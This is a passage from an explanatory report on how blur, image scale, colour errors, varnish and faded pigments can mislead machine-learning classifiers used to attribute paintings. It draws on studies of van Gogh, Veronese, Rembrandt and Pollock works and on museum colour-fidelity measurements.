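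The standards of the time would not have prevented the problem, because they controlled light and colour but not sharpness. In the viewers' questions that accompany PBS's *Art Authentication* (2008), Postma asks for an Ektachrome taken under standard lighting, preferably with a colour calibration card beside the painting. Van der Maaten and Postma's *Texton-Based Analysis of Paintings* uses an enlarged set of 117 van Gogh-related reproductions, in which each inch of painting corresponds to 196.3 pixels, but rescaling a blurred transparency to that resolution does not sharpen it.

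### Seven paintings and their copies

The Princeton group needed paintings that it knew to be originals or copies and could scan itself. Caspers, then a conservation student, painted seven small still lifes from objects in front of her and copied each one as exactly as she could. The originals took her about 20 minutes each and the copies about two hours. She used the same materials for an original and its copy, but a different set for each pair. Polatkan and colleagues let the paintings dry for about two weeks, then scanned them all face down on a flatbed scanner at 800 dots per inch. Each pixel covered 0.032 millimetres of paint, and scanning the paintings directly removed the film stage.

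Under these conditions, neither the hesitancy index nor a second measure the team had used before showed a consistent difference between originals and copies. The second measure was based on the energy of Gabor wavelets, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. Caspers had spent six times as long on each copy as on the original, so this was a good opportunity to find extra fine detail if slow, careful painting reliably left it.

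The result counts against the old interpretation, but it doesn't show that blur produced all of the earlier success. Caspers was copying her own recent work, which may take less effort than imitating van Gogh. The scale also differed. At 800 dots per inch, the two finest wavelet scales cover patterns about 0.06 to 0.25 millimetres wide, while at the 196.3 pixels per inch of the enlarged van Gogh set they would cover about 0.26 to 1 millimetre. The index would have missed any wobbles in that wider range on the Caspers scans. Blurring every van Gogh image to the same level and recalculating the index would have been a more direct check, but Polatkan and colleagues do not report doing this.

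### A richer set of features

The group then tried a more detailed description of the brushwork. It cut each scan into patches of 1024 by 1024 pixels, a little over three centimetres square, and applied a wavelet transform with six directions. In each direction the coefficients form a tree, with each coefficient linked to four at the next finer scale. The group modelled each tree as a hidden Markov tree, which assumes that every coefficient is in one of two unobserved states, "small" for smooth areas or "large" for edges, and that its state depends only on the state of the coefficient above it.

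For each of six directions, fitting the model to a patch gives the spread of the small coefficients and of the large ones at six scales, and two probabilities for each of the five steps between scales. This makes 6 × (2 × 6 + 2 × 5) = 132 numbers. The hesitancy index measured only how much fine detail an image had, while the tree also records whether detail at one scale tends to continue at the next, as it does along the edge of a stroke. Because the tree still includes the spread of coefficients at the finest scales, differences in blur could affect it too, so uniform scanning mattered as much as before.

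The group trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for a boundary between two groups of points, to separate patches of originals from patches of copies. They tried three training sets. The first contained patches from the six other pairs and none from the tested pair, so it did not include the tested combination of materials. The second added some patches from the tested pair. The third contained only patches from the tested pair, with training and test patches taken from different parts of the picture so that no part of the scene appeared in both. The table gives the percentage of patches classified correctly, with separate figures for copies and originals in brackets.

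| Pair | Surface and paint | Brushes | Trained on the other six pairs | Other pairs plus part of this one | This pair only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth board, oil | Soft and hard | 48 (22, 75) | 58 (44, 72) | 78 (78, 78) |
| 2 | Prepared canvas, oil | Soft and hard | 58 (58, 58) | 75 (67, 83) | 78 (67, 89) |
| 3 | Prepared canvas, acrylic | Soft and hard | 50 (33, 67) | 75 (72, 78) | 72 (55, 89) |
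| 4 | Bare linen, oil, thick paint | Soft | 50 (89, 11) | 50 (44, 56) | 75 (50, 100) |
| 5 | Chalk and glue, oil, thick paint | Soft | 63 (43, 83) | 58 (50, 66) | 50 (0, 100) |
| 6 | Prepared canvas, acrylic, thick paint | Soft | 50 (100, 0) | 50 (71, 29) | 38 (75, 0) |
| 7 | Smooth board, oil, blended | Soft | 67 (83, 50) | 72 (72, 72) | 55 (22, 88) |

When trained on the other pairs, the program averaged 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. For every pair except 2 and 7, it misclassified most of the patches from one of the two paintings. For pair 6, it called every patch a copy. Polatkan and colleagues conclude that their method could not yet generalise from one set of materials to another. This is a serious limitation for attribution, because the questioned painting seldom shares its exact materials with the reference works.

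Adding patches from the tested pair raised the average to 63%, and training on that pair alone gave 64%. Most of the gain came from the first three pairs, the only ones for which Caspers used hard brushes as well as soft ones. The researchers present these pairs as proof that image features can be used to distinguish a copy from an original when the scanning is uniform.

The samples are very small. In the tests on single pairs, most percentages are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each painting contributed nine test patches. If so, the 78% for pair 1 is 14 correct out of 18. Guessing would do at least that well about once in 65 tries, and the group tested seven pairs. Patches from one painting also resemble each other, so 18 patches carry less information than 18 independent pictures would.

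The two designs that use patches from the tested pair have a further weakness. Their training and test patches come from the same two objects, one original and one copy, so a program could succeed by learning any difference between the two boards, whether or not it has to do with copying. Two originals by Caspers in the same materials would have made a useful control, because a program that told them apart just as easily would not be detecting copies. The group could not run this control because it never had two different compositions in the same materials.

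The weave of the canvas was one such clue. Willke (2016), in *Forgery Detection in Paintings Using North Carolina Bird Series*, reports that a separate review of the Princeton work digitally removed the weave from the scans, trained on the cleaned images, and found that accuracy dropped. Some of the earlier success on canvas had probably come from the cloth, which careful scanning had recorded.

Caspers painted eight more pairs in 2012, all of birds, on board and in consistent materials. Willke's programs were generally accurate when trained and tested on patches from the same paintings, and less accurate when the paintings differed. Even in this set, a copy by another artist, Jan Dickey, was scanned at a different time and came out darker. Willke matched its brightness to the original in Photoshop before the analysis.

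Caspers painted all the originals and the copies that the Princeton group tested, so the experiments measured whether a program can tell a painter's first version from her own copy of it. Attribution usually means telling one artist from another, which may be easier. Neither these weak results nor better ones would show whether a program could attribute a van Gogh. The finding that does apply to attribution is that the old indices worked when sharpness varied with authenticity and failed on scans where it did not.

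### Leaving out the finest scales

The same laboratory also tried discarding the detail most affected by image capture. In *Stylistic Analysis of Paintings Using Wavelets and Machine Learning*, Jafarpour, Polatkan and colleagues tried to separate flower paintings by van Gogh and Adolphe Monticelli, who influenced him, from those of their contemporaries. They left out the finest scales because these reflected image contrast more than brushwork, a risk they compared to the blur problem. Their best classifier had an error rate of 23%, which is probably too low because they mixed patches from all the paintings before dividing the patches into training and test groups. They planned to keep paintings separate in future work.

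Discarding the finest scales can also discard information about the painter. Van der Maaten and Postma argue that the smallest details may include the marks of individual brush hairs, and warn that filters that smooth an image can remove them. They matched small squares of raw pixels instead, to keep these details. The finest scales may therefore be among the most informative about the painter, but scans also differ most at those scales, so a program that uses them needs images of equal sharpness.

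### A disputed Veronese

The same question applies to the neural network in *Painting authentication using CNNs and sliding window feature extraction* (Ruiz de Miras, Vílchez and colleagues, January 2026). The study examined a *Holy Family* in a private Spanish collection. An inscription on the back links the painting to the sixteenth-century Venetian painter Paolo Veronese, but could also mean that it is a copy or a workshop product. Earlier chemical and spectral analyses had found its materials consistent with Italian Renaissance practice but did not establish who painted it.

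The researchers trained the network on only six paintings, all of the Holy Family. Four were by Veronese, one was from his workshop and one was by Benedetto Caliari, whom they class among Veronese's disciples or followers. They cropped each image to a square, reduced it to 640 by 640 pixels, and cut it into 729 overlapping patches of 64 by 64 pixels, for 4,374 patches in all. For each patch, the network received the colour image, a grey version and a map of its edges. The network can learn brushwork from the edge map, but the map, like the hesitancy index, depends on how sharp the photograph is.

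The team trained the network on five paintings and tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until it had tested on all six. The network classified 94.51% of the patches correctly. It did better on the Veroneses (97.15%) than on the other two paintings (89.23%).

The result is probably too high because the team, like Chen and Alves-Oliveira, kept the version of the network that performed best on each held-out painting. Each painting has only one correct answer, so this method favours versions that tend to give that answer. The test also included only two paintings that were not by Veronese, regardless of the number of patches.

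All six training images came from WikiArt, so the network could not have learned to separate Veronese from his circle by recognising the website. The files may still differ, since WikiArt collects reproductions from many sources. The further tests, however, used the four Veroneses and four pictures by other hands, and no source supplied both. To test each Veronese, the team retrained the network without that painting. The table lists the image sources given in the study, along with the scores of the team's own network and of MobileNetV2, a larger network already trained on everyday photographs. Each score is the mean probability of Veronese across the patches.

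| Test painting | Source of the image | Team's network | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Veronese | WikiArt | 99.9% | 72.8% |
| 2, Veronese | WikiArt | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| 3, Veronese | WikiArt | 86.8% | 62.8% |
| 4, Veronese | WikiArt | 89.2% | 69.0% |
| 7, seventeenth-century copy | MutualArt website | 32.6% | 56.1% |
| 8, seventeenth-century copy | Website of a Spanish foundation | 34.2% | 72.7% |
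| 9, copy by an art student | The team's laboratory | 36.7% | 34.3% |
| 10, modern replica of painting 4 | Website of Reprodart | 11.9% | 71.7% |

Every genuine Veronese in the test came from WikiArt, and every picture by another hand came from somewhere else. Ruiz de Miras and colleagues' own network separated the two groups cleanly, which they take as evidence that it recognises Veronese's technique. However, it could also have responded to differences in compression, sharpness or colour between WikiArt's files and the rest, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. The researchers particularly credit the network with giving the lowest score of all to the modern replica of painting 4, although its composition is identical to the original's. A modern canvas differs from a sixteenth-century one in its brushwork, but a photograph from a reproduction seller's website may also differ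 from a museum reproduction in ways unrelated to paint.

The source given for that replica is also inconsistent. The text and the list of paintings name Reprodart, but a figure caption credits WikiArt's image of the Veronese itself. The WikiArt image may appear only in the illustration. If the network scored that file, however, the 11.9% would be a low score for a genuine Veronese rather than for a replica.

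The Veronese case is a weaker example of confounding than the van Gogh case, where Polatkan and colleagues measured the blur and showed that it was associated with authenticity. In the Veronese study the pattern is in where the images came from, and nobody has shown that the sources differ in a way that affects the network. MobileNetV2's results are some evidence against a simple effect of source, because it gave two of the pictures from outside WikiArt scores above 70%, as high as those of the genuine works. A different network may respond to different properties of a file.

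Ruiz de Miras and colleagues' network gave the disputed painting a score of 61.0%, between those of the two groups. They suggest that workshop assistants took part, that later restoration altered the surface, or that the workshop painted it under close supervision. None of these explanations involves the photograph, but the image does not appear to have come from WikiArt, which supplied the pictures by Veronese and his workshop. The unfamiliar source could have lowered the score of a genuine Veronese or produced a middling score for a copy.

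The reported confidence interval, 58.0% to 64.0%, reflects only the variation between patches in one photograph. Its calculation assumes that the 729 patches are independent, although they overlap by 65%. Only about 100 patches of that size fit into the image without overlapping. With 100 independent patches and the same spread of scores, the interval would be about 53% to 69%. A second photograph could move the mean outside even this wider interval.

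The researchers cite MobileNetV2's similar score for the painting, 63.6%, as support. But MobileNetV2 scored the genuine Veroneses between 62.8% and 73.0%, and two paintings by other artists at 71.7% and 72.7%. A score of 63.6% could fit a painting by Veronese or by someone else, so the agreement between the networks is weak evidence.

It would be fairly easy to test whether the image source explains the high scores. The study's list of paintings includes museum pages for three of the four Veroneses, at the Yale University Art Gallery, the Musée Fabre and the Uffizi. If the network, retrained without each painting as before, still scored the museums' own photographs above 80%, the high scores would not depend on WikiArt's files. Holy Family pictures from WikiArt by painters outside Veronese's circle would test the reverse, whether WikiArt's files score highly regardless of the painter. The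 team has published its code and images, so other researchers could run both tests.

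## How does image scale change an attribution?

Two equally sharp photographs can differ in physical resolution, the number of pixels that cover each centimetre of paint. Physical resolution depends on both the size of the painting and the pixel dimensions of the image. The same brushstroke can be 50 pixels wide in one image and 3 in another, and a network trained on strokes of one width may respond quite differently to the other.

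### Image size and physical resolution

An image's size is its width and height in pixels. Dividing these by the painting's dimensions in centimetres gives the physical resolution. An image 4,000 pixels on its long side has 100 pixels per centimetre if it shows a panel 40 centimetres long, but only about 6.6 if it shows Rubens's *Great Last Judgment* in Munich, an altarpiece 608.5 centimetres high.

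| | 40 cm panel | 608.5 cm altarpiece |
|---|---|---|
| Physical resolution of the file | 100 pixels per cm | 6.6 pixels per cm |
| Width of a 5 mm brushstroke | 50 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| Paint covered by a patch 224 pixels wide | 2.2 cm | 34 cm |
| Physical resolution after shrinking the long side to 224 pixels | 5.6 pixels per cm | 0.37 pixels per cm |
| Width of the same brushstroke after shrinking | 2.8 pixels | 0.18 pixels |

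Photographs of a panel about 40 centimetres across and an altarpiece about 6 metres across can have the same pixel count, but the panel's photograph then has 15 times the physical resolution. Shrinking both images to 224 pixels across keeps that ratio and removes the brushwork from both. On the panel, a stroke about 5 millimetres wide then covers less than three pixels, too few to show its bristle marks. On the altarpiece, each pixel averages an area 27 millimetres wide, enough for five such strokes side by side.

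*Exploring the influence of scale on artist attribution* (van Noord and Postma, 2015) converts physical resolution into viewing distance. An image with one pixel per millimetre holds about as much detail as a person with normal sight can see from 3.5 metres, while ten pixels per millimetre corresponds to 34 centimetres. By the same conversion, shrinking an image of the panel to 224 pixels is like looking at the panel from 6 metres, and shrinking an image of the altarpiece to that size is like looking at the altarpiece from more than 90 metres.

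### Why convolutional networks are not scale-invariant

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image, so a stroke that moves to another part of the picture produces the same response in a new place. This does not hold when the stroke changes size. In one dimension, a filter w turns an image f into the response

R(x) = ∫ w(u) f(x − u) du.

Enlarging the image by a factor s replaces f(x) with f(x/s). Substituting u = sv then gives

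∫ w(u) f((x − u)/s) du = s ∫ w(sv) f(x/s − v) dv.

The right-hand side contains the original image and a filter s times narrower. Enlarging a picture by a factor of s therefore has the same effect on the first layer as making all its filters s times narrower, apart from the strength and spacing of the responses. To recover its response to the original picture, the network would need a second filter s times wider than the first.

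A filter nine pixels wide with the weights −1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 responds differently to wide and narrow strokes. If a stroke of brightness 100 on a ground of 0 is 3 pixels wide, the filter returns 600 at its centre. If the stroke is 50 pixels wide, the filter returns 0 at the centre and at most 300 near each edge. A later layer that had learned to use the single strong peak would receive two weaker ones, nearly 50 pixels apart.

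Later layers combine these responses over larger and larger regions. In a deep network, one output may describe a region of 64 by 64 pixels (van Noord and Postma, 2016, *Learning scale-variant and scale-invariant features for deep image classification*). On the panel in the example, that region is 6.4 millimetres wide, little more than one brushstroke. On the altarpiece it is nearly ten centimetres wide and could contain most of a painted hand.

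A network can learn to recognise features at several sizes if its training images show them at those sizes, so developers often resize the images at random. Van Noord and Postma point out that the network then needs extra filters for the resized versions of each feature. The extra filters make the network harder to train and more likely to memorise its examples, so in practice the method works only for small changes of scale.

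### How accuracy changes with image size

For their 2015 study, van Noord and Postma collected 58,630 photographs from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam of prints by 210 artists, with at least 96 prints per artist. They made four versions of the collection at different image sizes and trained a separate network on each. Mean class accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each artist so that the most prolific printmakers do not dominate, was 67.0% for images 256 pixels on a side, 73.4% at 512 pixels, 73.1% at 1,024 and 72.9% at 2,048. Guessing would give about 0.5%.

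Average accuracy was similar at the three larger image sizes, but the trend varied by artist. Accuracy rose with image size for 119 artists, fell for 82 and showed no clear difference for 9. Results for individual artists at 256 pixels correlated at 0.71 with those at 512, but only 0.29 with those at 2,048. Van Noord and Postma suggest that some artists compose scenes in a distinctive way, which is easier to pick out in a small image. The best size also depends on the other artists in the set. For example, two engravers with similar line work but different subjects would be easier to tell apart at a coarse scale.

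Some of these trends are probably due to chance. The test set held a fifth of the images, so an artist with 96 prints had about 19 test prints, and one extra mistake would lower that artist's accuracy by about five percentage points. The four networks also differed in how much of each image they were trained on at a time. All of them trained on crops 224 pixels square, which cover 77% of a 256-pixel image but only 1.2% of a 2,048-pixel one, so the lowest-resolution network learned from most of each composition and the highest-resolution network from small details.

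Each network was also tested only on images of the size it had trained on. The study shows that accuracy depends on scale, but it does not test a mismatch in scale, such as a network trained on large museum files receiving a small auction photograph. A mismatch could affect accuracy much more than the few points that separate these networks, and one test with two cameras worked only after the researchers had matched the scale of the images.

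In 2016, van Noord and Postma repeated the experiment on the same prints but shrank the images differently. Dropping every second pixel can create patterns that are not in the print, an error called aliasing. For example, lines that repeat every three pixels would appear to repeat every six. To avoid this, van Noord and Postma blurred each image slightly before halving it. The blur reduces the three-pixel lines to about 6% of their contrast, leaving almost nothing to turn into false lines. They also combined the four networks by averaging their outputs.

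The table shows results from both studies. The approximate physical resolutions in the second column are based on a print size of about 25 centimetres across, which is the size of most of the prints. In the 2016 study, accuracy means precision, the share of a network's attributions to an artist that are correct. The last column gives recall, the share of an artist's prints that the network attributed to that artist.

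| Image size (pixels) | Pixels per cm, 25 cm print | 2015 accuracy | 2016 accuracy | 2016 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | 67.0% | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| 512 | 20 | 73.4% | 75.7% | 69.7% |
| 1,024 | 41 | 73.1% | 67.7% | 44.1% |
| 2,048 | 82 | 72.9% | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| All four combined | | | 82.1% | 72.5% |

At 2,048 pixels the two studies' results differ by 11 points, although they used the same collection and almost the same network. The second study fixed the length of the shorter side and kept each print's proportions, which may account for part of the gap. The case for very large images is weaker than it appears from the 2015 averages. On average, the 2016 network for the largest size failed to attribute more than 60% of an artist's prints to that artist.

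The 2,048-pixel network was the weakest of the four, but it still contributed to the combination. Averaging it with the 512-pixel network gave 80.2%, while averaging the 512-pixel network with the more accurate 256-pixel one gave 78.1%. The coarse and fine networks made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Scale affected precision much more for some artists than for others. Precision for the Japanese printmaker Totoya Hokkei was 100% at the smallest size and 0% at the other three, while for Lucas Vorsterman it stayed between 84% and 90% at all four.

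Combining scales does not make up for a low-resolution photograph. The method first resizes every image so that its shorter side is 2,048 pixels. An auction photograph with a shorter side of 800 pixels would be enlarged about two and a half times, and the networks for the two largest sizes would receive blur where they had learned to find fine lines. All the images in both studies came from one museum, so neither study measured how much accuracy would be lost.

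### The 300 dpi objection

In his CODART article, Büttner objects that companies compare pixels that have no fixed relation to the size of the paintings. Picture agencies commonly supply files at 300 dots per inch (dpi), but that figure describes the file, not the painting. In his example, files of a 30 by 20 centimetre oil sketch and of the *Great Last Judgment*, an altarpiece measuring 608.5 by 463.5 centimetres, can both be labelled 300 dpi. Yet the best available image of the altarpiece has, by his count, only 30 pixels per square centimetre of the painting.

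The arithmetic supports Büttner. Thirty pixels per square centimetre is about 5.5 (the square root of 30) per linear centimetre, so the whole altarpiece takes up about 3,330 by 2,540 pixels, or 8.5 million. A sketch photographed at a true 300 pixels per inch has 118 pixels per centimetre and takes up 3,540 by 2,360 pixels, or 8.4 million. The two images have almost the same number of pixels, but the sketch has nearly 22 times as many per linear centimetre. He exaggerates, though, when he says that the altarpiece's pixels would look like bathroom tiles at full size, since each would be 1.8 millimetres wide.

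The dpi label only sets the size of the printed picture. At 300 dpi, the image of the altarpiece prints 28 centimetres high. Photographing the altarpiece itself at 300 pixels per inch would take almost four billion pixels. The label does give the pixels per inch of the painting when someone lays the painting directly on a flatbed scanner, as the Princeton group did with Caspers's still lifes.

Büttner's objection also applies to software that ignores the label and goes by pixel count, such as the program of Schaerf and colleagues, which changes its patch grid at a threshold of 1,024 pixels and resizes every patch to 256 pixels. If a painting's shorter side measures 40 centimetres and the file has 1,050 pixels on that side, the program cuts a four-by-four grid, each patch covers 10 centimetres, and the network receives 25.6 pixels per centimetre. If the file has 1,000 pixels on that side,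 the grid is two by two, each patch covers 20 centimetres, and the network receives 12.8 pixels per centimetre. Reducing the pixel count by about 5% thus halves the size of every brushstroke in the grid patches. The network was trained on strokes at several sizes, but the study did not test whether verdicts changed with file size. Schaerf and colleagues call for methods unaffected by resolution and scale.

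### Rescaling to a fixed number of pixels per centimetre

The direct reply to Büttner is to measure each painting and resize its image so that every centimetre of paint takes up the same number of pixels. Frank and Frank (2019), in *Salient Slices*, used 26.81 pixels per centimetre for Rembrandt portraits and 25 for van Gogh landscapes. They chose these values partly by eye, judging that a tile 100 pixels wide needed at least 25 pixels per centimetre, and found no detectable difference in performance between the two. Frank and Frank (2020), in *A Neural Network Looks at Leonardo's(?) Salvator Mundi*, also used 25.

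Resizing multiplies the image dimensions by

r = (target pixels per cm × painting's length in cm) / (file's length in pixels).

For the 40-centimetre panel above, r = 25 × 40 / 4,000 = 0.25, so the image shrinks to a quarter of its width. For the altarpiece, r = 3.8, and the software would have to interpolate most of the pixels. The formula needs an accurate measurement and a tightly cropped photograph. If the photograph includes a frame that adds five centimetres on each side of the panel and the user enters 40 centimetres, every brushstroke comes out 20% too small.

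Once the resolution is fixed, a tile's width in pixels corresponds to a known width of paint. In Frank and Frank's tests, accuracy for Rembrandt peaked with tiles of 450 pixels, about 17 centimetres and roughly the size of a face. For van Gogh it peaked at 100 to 150 pixels, or 4 to 6 centimetres, and for Leonardo at 350 pixels, or 14 centimetres. These differences fit van Noord and Postma's finding that the best scale varies by artist. When Frank and Frank confined the Rembrandt network to tiles that showed only brushwork, it did little better than guessing. Their tests were small, with 25 images in the Rembrandt test set and only two works credited to Leonardo in the Leonardo set. Like Chen and Alves-Oliveira, they probably inflated their accuracy by keeping the version of each network that did best on the test images.

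A fixed resolution has to be low enough for the lowest-resolution image in the set, which discards detail from all the others. At 25 pixels per centimetre, each pixel covers 0.4 millimetres, and the finest pattern the image can hold repeats every 0.8 millimetres. Van der Maaten and Postma's van Gogh images hold patterns as fine as 0.26 millimetres, and rescaling them to this resolution would remove most of the range in which they looked for brush-hair marks. Van Noord and Postma left their prints unscaled to avoid losing fine detail, although they suspected that tighter control of physical resolution would help training.

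Frank and Frank also tried 50 pixels per centimetre and got substantially worse results for Rembrandt at every tile size. They blame the emphasis on smaller features and photographic blur, which became visible at that scale. However, the higher scale also excluded many source images. Their largest tiles, at 650 pixels, covered only 13 centimetres, less than the 17 that had worked best. So the result does not show that finer detail is useless for Rembrandt. Afifi and colleagues used 50 pixels per centimetre for Rubens, so developers have not settled on a value.

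Rescaling can reduce differences in sharpness as well as scale, but some can remain. If a photograph at 100 pixels per centimetre has a blur of half a pixel, shrinking it to 25 pixels per centimetre cuts the blur to an eighth of a new pixel. By the formula for lens blur, a pattern that repeats every four new pixels then keeps 98% of its contrast. A photograph that started at 25 pixels per centimetre with the same half-pixel blur is not shrunk, and the same pattern keeps only 73%. Frank and Frank accepted source images whose resolutions differed by up to about five times, so their rescaled files could still differ in this way. If the artist's files tended to be larger than the imitators', the network could learn sharpness instead of authorship, as the hesitancy index appears to have done with van Gogh.

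Büttner describes a dilemma with very large paintings. To include the *Great Last Judgment* in the training set, a developer can either enlarge its image more than fourfold, which adds pixels but no detail, or reduce all the other Rubens images to 5.5 pixels per centimetre, at which a 5-millimetre stroke is less than three pixels wide. Frank and Frank rejected any image below their target resolution, which avoids the distortion but excludes works that exist only in low-resolution photographs. A new photograph of the altarpiece, taken in overlapping sections, would solve the problem for that painting.

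### Tiles at several scales, and transformers

Training on many scales at once suits some artists better than others. In *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock poured paintings*, Smith, Holt and colleagues (2024) cut 588 artworks into tiles of many sizes, producing 97,275 Pollock tiles and 150,242 others. Earlier studies had found that Pollock's poured patterns are fractal, meaning that they look statistically similar at different magnifications, so a small tile should resemble a large one. A network trained on these tiles separated Pollocks from other works with 98.9% accuracy. Its scores also correlated strongly with how consistent Pollock's characteristics were across tile sizes.

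A classifier that mixes scales is best suited to an artist whose work looks alike at every magnification. The argument does not apply to Rembrandt, whose faces look nothing like his brushstrokes. The accuracy may also be somewhat high, because Smith and colleagues chose the passing score that best separated Pollocks from the other paintings.

They also compared several types of network and preferred ResNet50, a convolutional network, to newer vision transformers. A transformer divides an image into small squares and uses a mechanism called attention to let each square's description draw on the others. The Swin Transformer that Schaerf and colleagues used also merges neighbouring squares in stages, so it describes fine marks and then larger shapes. This combines information from several scales within one image, but it does not make a 50-pixel stroke equivalent to a 3-pixel one. The Swin Transformer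 outperformed EfficientNetB5 on imitations, but the test did not vary image scale.

Some recent transformers accept larger images. Walton and Harth (2026), in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, resize the shorter side of each image to 1,120 pixels rather than 224, crop a central square, and divide it into 4,900 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Their network correctly assigned 724 of 730 paintings to one of Raphael's associates or to a group of later copies. The validation set had only 2,987 paintings from all periods, so these 730 probably included some that were used in training.

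The larger input keeps more detail, but its physical resolution still depends on the size of the painting. On a painting whose shorter side is 40 centimetres, each 16-pixel square covers about 6 millimetres of paint. On the *Great Last Judgment*, whose shorter side is 463.5 centimetres, it covers 6.6 centimetres. The same input unit would cover a single stroke in the smaller painting and a whole passage of drapery in the larger one.

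Transformers can also work with patches of fixed physical size. The *MPEX AI Digital Twins Milestone Report* (2026), from a materials-science project on damaged surfaces, describes a set of images with widely varying resolutions. The researchers fixed the patch width at tens of micrometres, let the number of pixels per patch vary with the image, and passed the patches to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer. They excluded patches from images too coarse to show the surface texture. Developers could do the same with paintings if they know each painting's dimensions and are willing to leave out works with no adequate photograph.

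## What do colour errors, varnish and faded pigments do to a classifier?

The colours in a photograph can differ from the painting's original colours for two reasons. The photograph may misrecord the painting because of a poor white balance (the correction for the colour of the light), a wrong colour profile (the table that translates a device's numbers into standard colours) or a sensor that responds to paint differently from the eye. The painting itself may also have changed because its varnish has yellowed, its pigments have faded or a restorer has cleaned or retouched it. Both alter the pixels the classifier receives, but a colour chart photographed beside the painting can help correct only the errors in the photograph.

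### How far photographs of one painting differ

Büttner writes in his CODART article that online reproductions often make a painting's colour quality unrecognisable, and he counts this as a likely source of error for attribution software. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg downloaded every plausible copy they could find of several famous artworks. They found 26 versions of Gustav Klimt's *Danaë*, in which the limbs could be tan, pink, grey or even green, according to their account quoted in Material / Image Research Lab's *The “art” of reproduction*. In FlowingData's *Art reproduction incongruencies* (2011), copies of Man Ray's *Tears* range from grey to green.

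Some of these versions come from museums' older files. The Metropolitan Museum of Art photographed van Gogh's *Sunflowers* (1887) in black and white in 1949, on colour film in 1983, and digitally in 2007 and 2025. According to The Met's *On Color Fidelity*, film often exaggerated the painting's strong colours and turned its blues purple. The museum scanned the 1983 transparency in 2006, and similar scans circulate online alongside book reproductions and gallery snapshots.

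Imaging specialists measure such differences with Delta E 2000, a number for how different two colours look to a person. A value of 1 is a just noticeable difference, and most people easily see a difference above 3. In *Direct Digital Capture of Cultural Heritage*, Berns and Frey (2005) asked photographers at four American museums to photograph the same two test paintings in their usual way. Berns and Frey compared 22 areas of uniform paint with readings from a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Three of the museums adjusted the colours by eye before filing the image.

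| Museum | Lamps | Mean Delta E before editing | Mean Delta E after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fluorescent | 12.3 | Not edited |
| 2 | Tungsten halogen | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | Xenon flash | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| 4 | Metal halide | 12.7 | 9.7 |

Even the best result was more than twice the colour difference that most people notice easily, and editing by eye helped at only one of the three museums. The averages don't show the direction of the error. Museum 1 exaggerated contrast and saturation, while museum 4 made most colours lighter and more saturated. Museum 1 reported a gamma of 1.8, but the measured values were 3.13 for red, 3.09 for green and 2.19 for blue. When tone curves differ between channels, a colour cast can change with brightness, and multiplying each channel by one number can't remove it.

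Good museum photography has improved since then. The Met reports an average Delta E of 2 for ten spots measured on *Sunflowers* in 2025. But a training set contains whatever files exist, including those from 1983 and 2005.

### Paints that match under only one light

Two paints made from different pigments can look identical under one lamp and different under another, an effect called metamerism. It follows from the image equation, which sums the product of light, reflectance and sensitivity over all wavelengths, so different reflectances can give the same total.

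Suppose a camera's red channel responds equally to light at 600 and 700 nanometres and to nothing else. The original paint reflects 20% of the light at both wavelengths. A restorer's retouching reflects 5% at 600 and 35% at 700.

| Lamp | Original paint | Retouching |
|---|---|---|
| Equal light at both wavelengths | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40 |
| Twice as much light at 700 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75 |

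Under the second lamp, white balance would divide the red channel by 1.5, which returns the original paint to 0.40 but leaves the retouching at 0.50. No single correction for the whole picture brings both back to 0.40. Even if the restorer matched the colours carefully under the first lamp, the photograph shows the retouching 25% too strong in red. A classifier's heat map could mark that patch as the work of another hand.

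Metamerism also arises between a camera and the eye. Berns and Frey scored four cameras from 0 to 1 on how closely their sensitivity followed human vision. The cameras scored between 0.79 and 0.82, while cameras designed for accurate colour exceed 0.9. Berns and Frey also asked each photographer to find the best match between two sliding strips of colours, then used the camera's image to work out which pair the camera recorded as most alike. The two matches differed.

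Blue paint is especially hard to photograph accurately. Cobalt blue reflects some light at the far red end of the spectrum, where the eye is not very sensitive, and museum 1's camera recorded the blues as much too red. The film photographs of *Sunflowers* had a similar colour error. A classifier trained on such files could learn that van Gogh's blues are slightly purple and give an accurate photograph a lower score.

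### Changes in the painting

Natural resin varnish yellows with age because it absorbs more and more blue light. Light passes through the varnish on its way to the paint and again on its way out, so the varnish absorbs some of it twice. If a layer transmits 95% of red light, 90% of green and 80% of blue on each pass, the three pixel values fall to about 90%, 81% and 64% of their values without varnish. In the image this looks much like a warm white-balance error combined with underexposure. Varnish can also collect dirt. The darkened surface of Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* helped give the painting its name, and the painting became visibly brighter when restorers cleaned it in the 1940s.

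A colour chart doesn't reveal yellowed varnish, because the chart has no varnish on it. Even a perfectly calibrated photograph reproduces the yellow layer.

Each pigment changes differently, so the colour error varies from stroke to stroke. In a letter of October 1888, van Gogh described the walls in his painting of his bedroom as pale violet. They now look blue because the red lake (a dye fixed onto a white powder) in the mixture has faded. Some kinds of chrome yellow, which he used heavily in his sunflower paintings, darken towards brown when light alters the chromium compound at the surface.

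Local changes like this can affect brushwork measurements as well as colour. If a painter laid violet strokes beside blue ones and the red pigment in the violet has since faded, the strokes become more alike and the edges between them weaken. A filter then detects less texture there, however sharp the photograph is.

Ageing can also confound a classifier. Accepted works by an old master are centuries old, while many forgeries and student copies are recent, so a network might learn to treat yellowed varnish as a sign of the artist. It could then accept an old workshop copy and reject an original that a museum has just cleaned.

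### From a colour cast to a different verdict

A small invented classifier shows how a colour error reaches the score. It uses only the average red, green and blue of a patch, each between 0 and 1, and computes

z = 2 − 8R + 0G + 8B

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit z has no upper or lower limit, and the second line converts it into a score s between 0 and 1. The weights (−8, 0, 8) mean that red lowers the artist's score, blue raises it and green has no effect.

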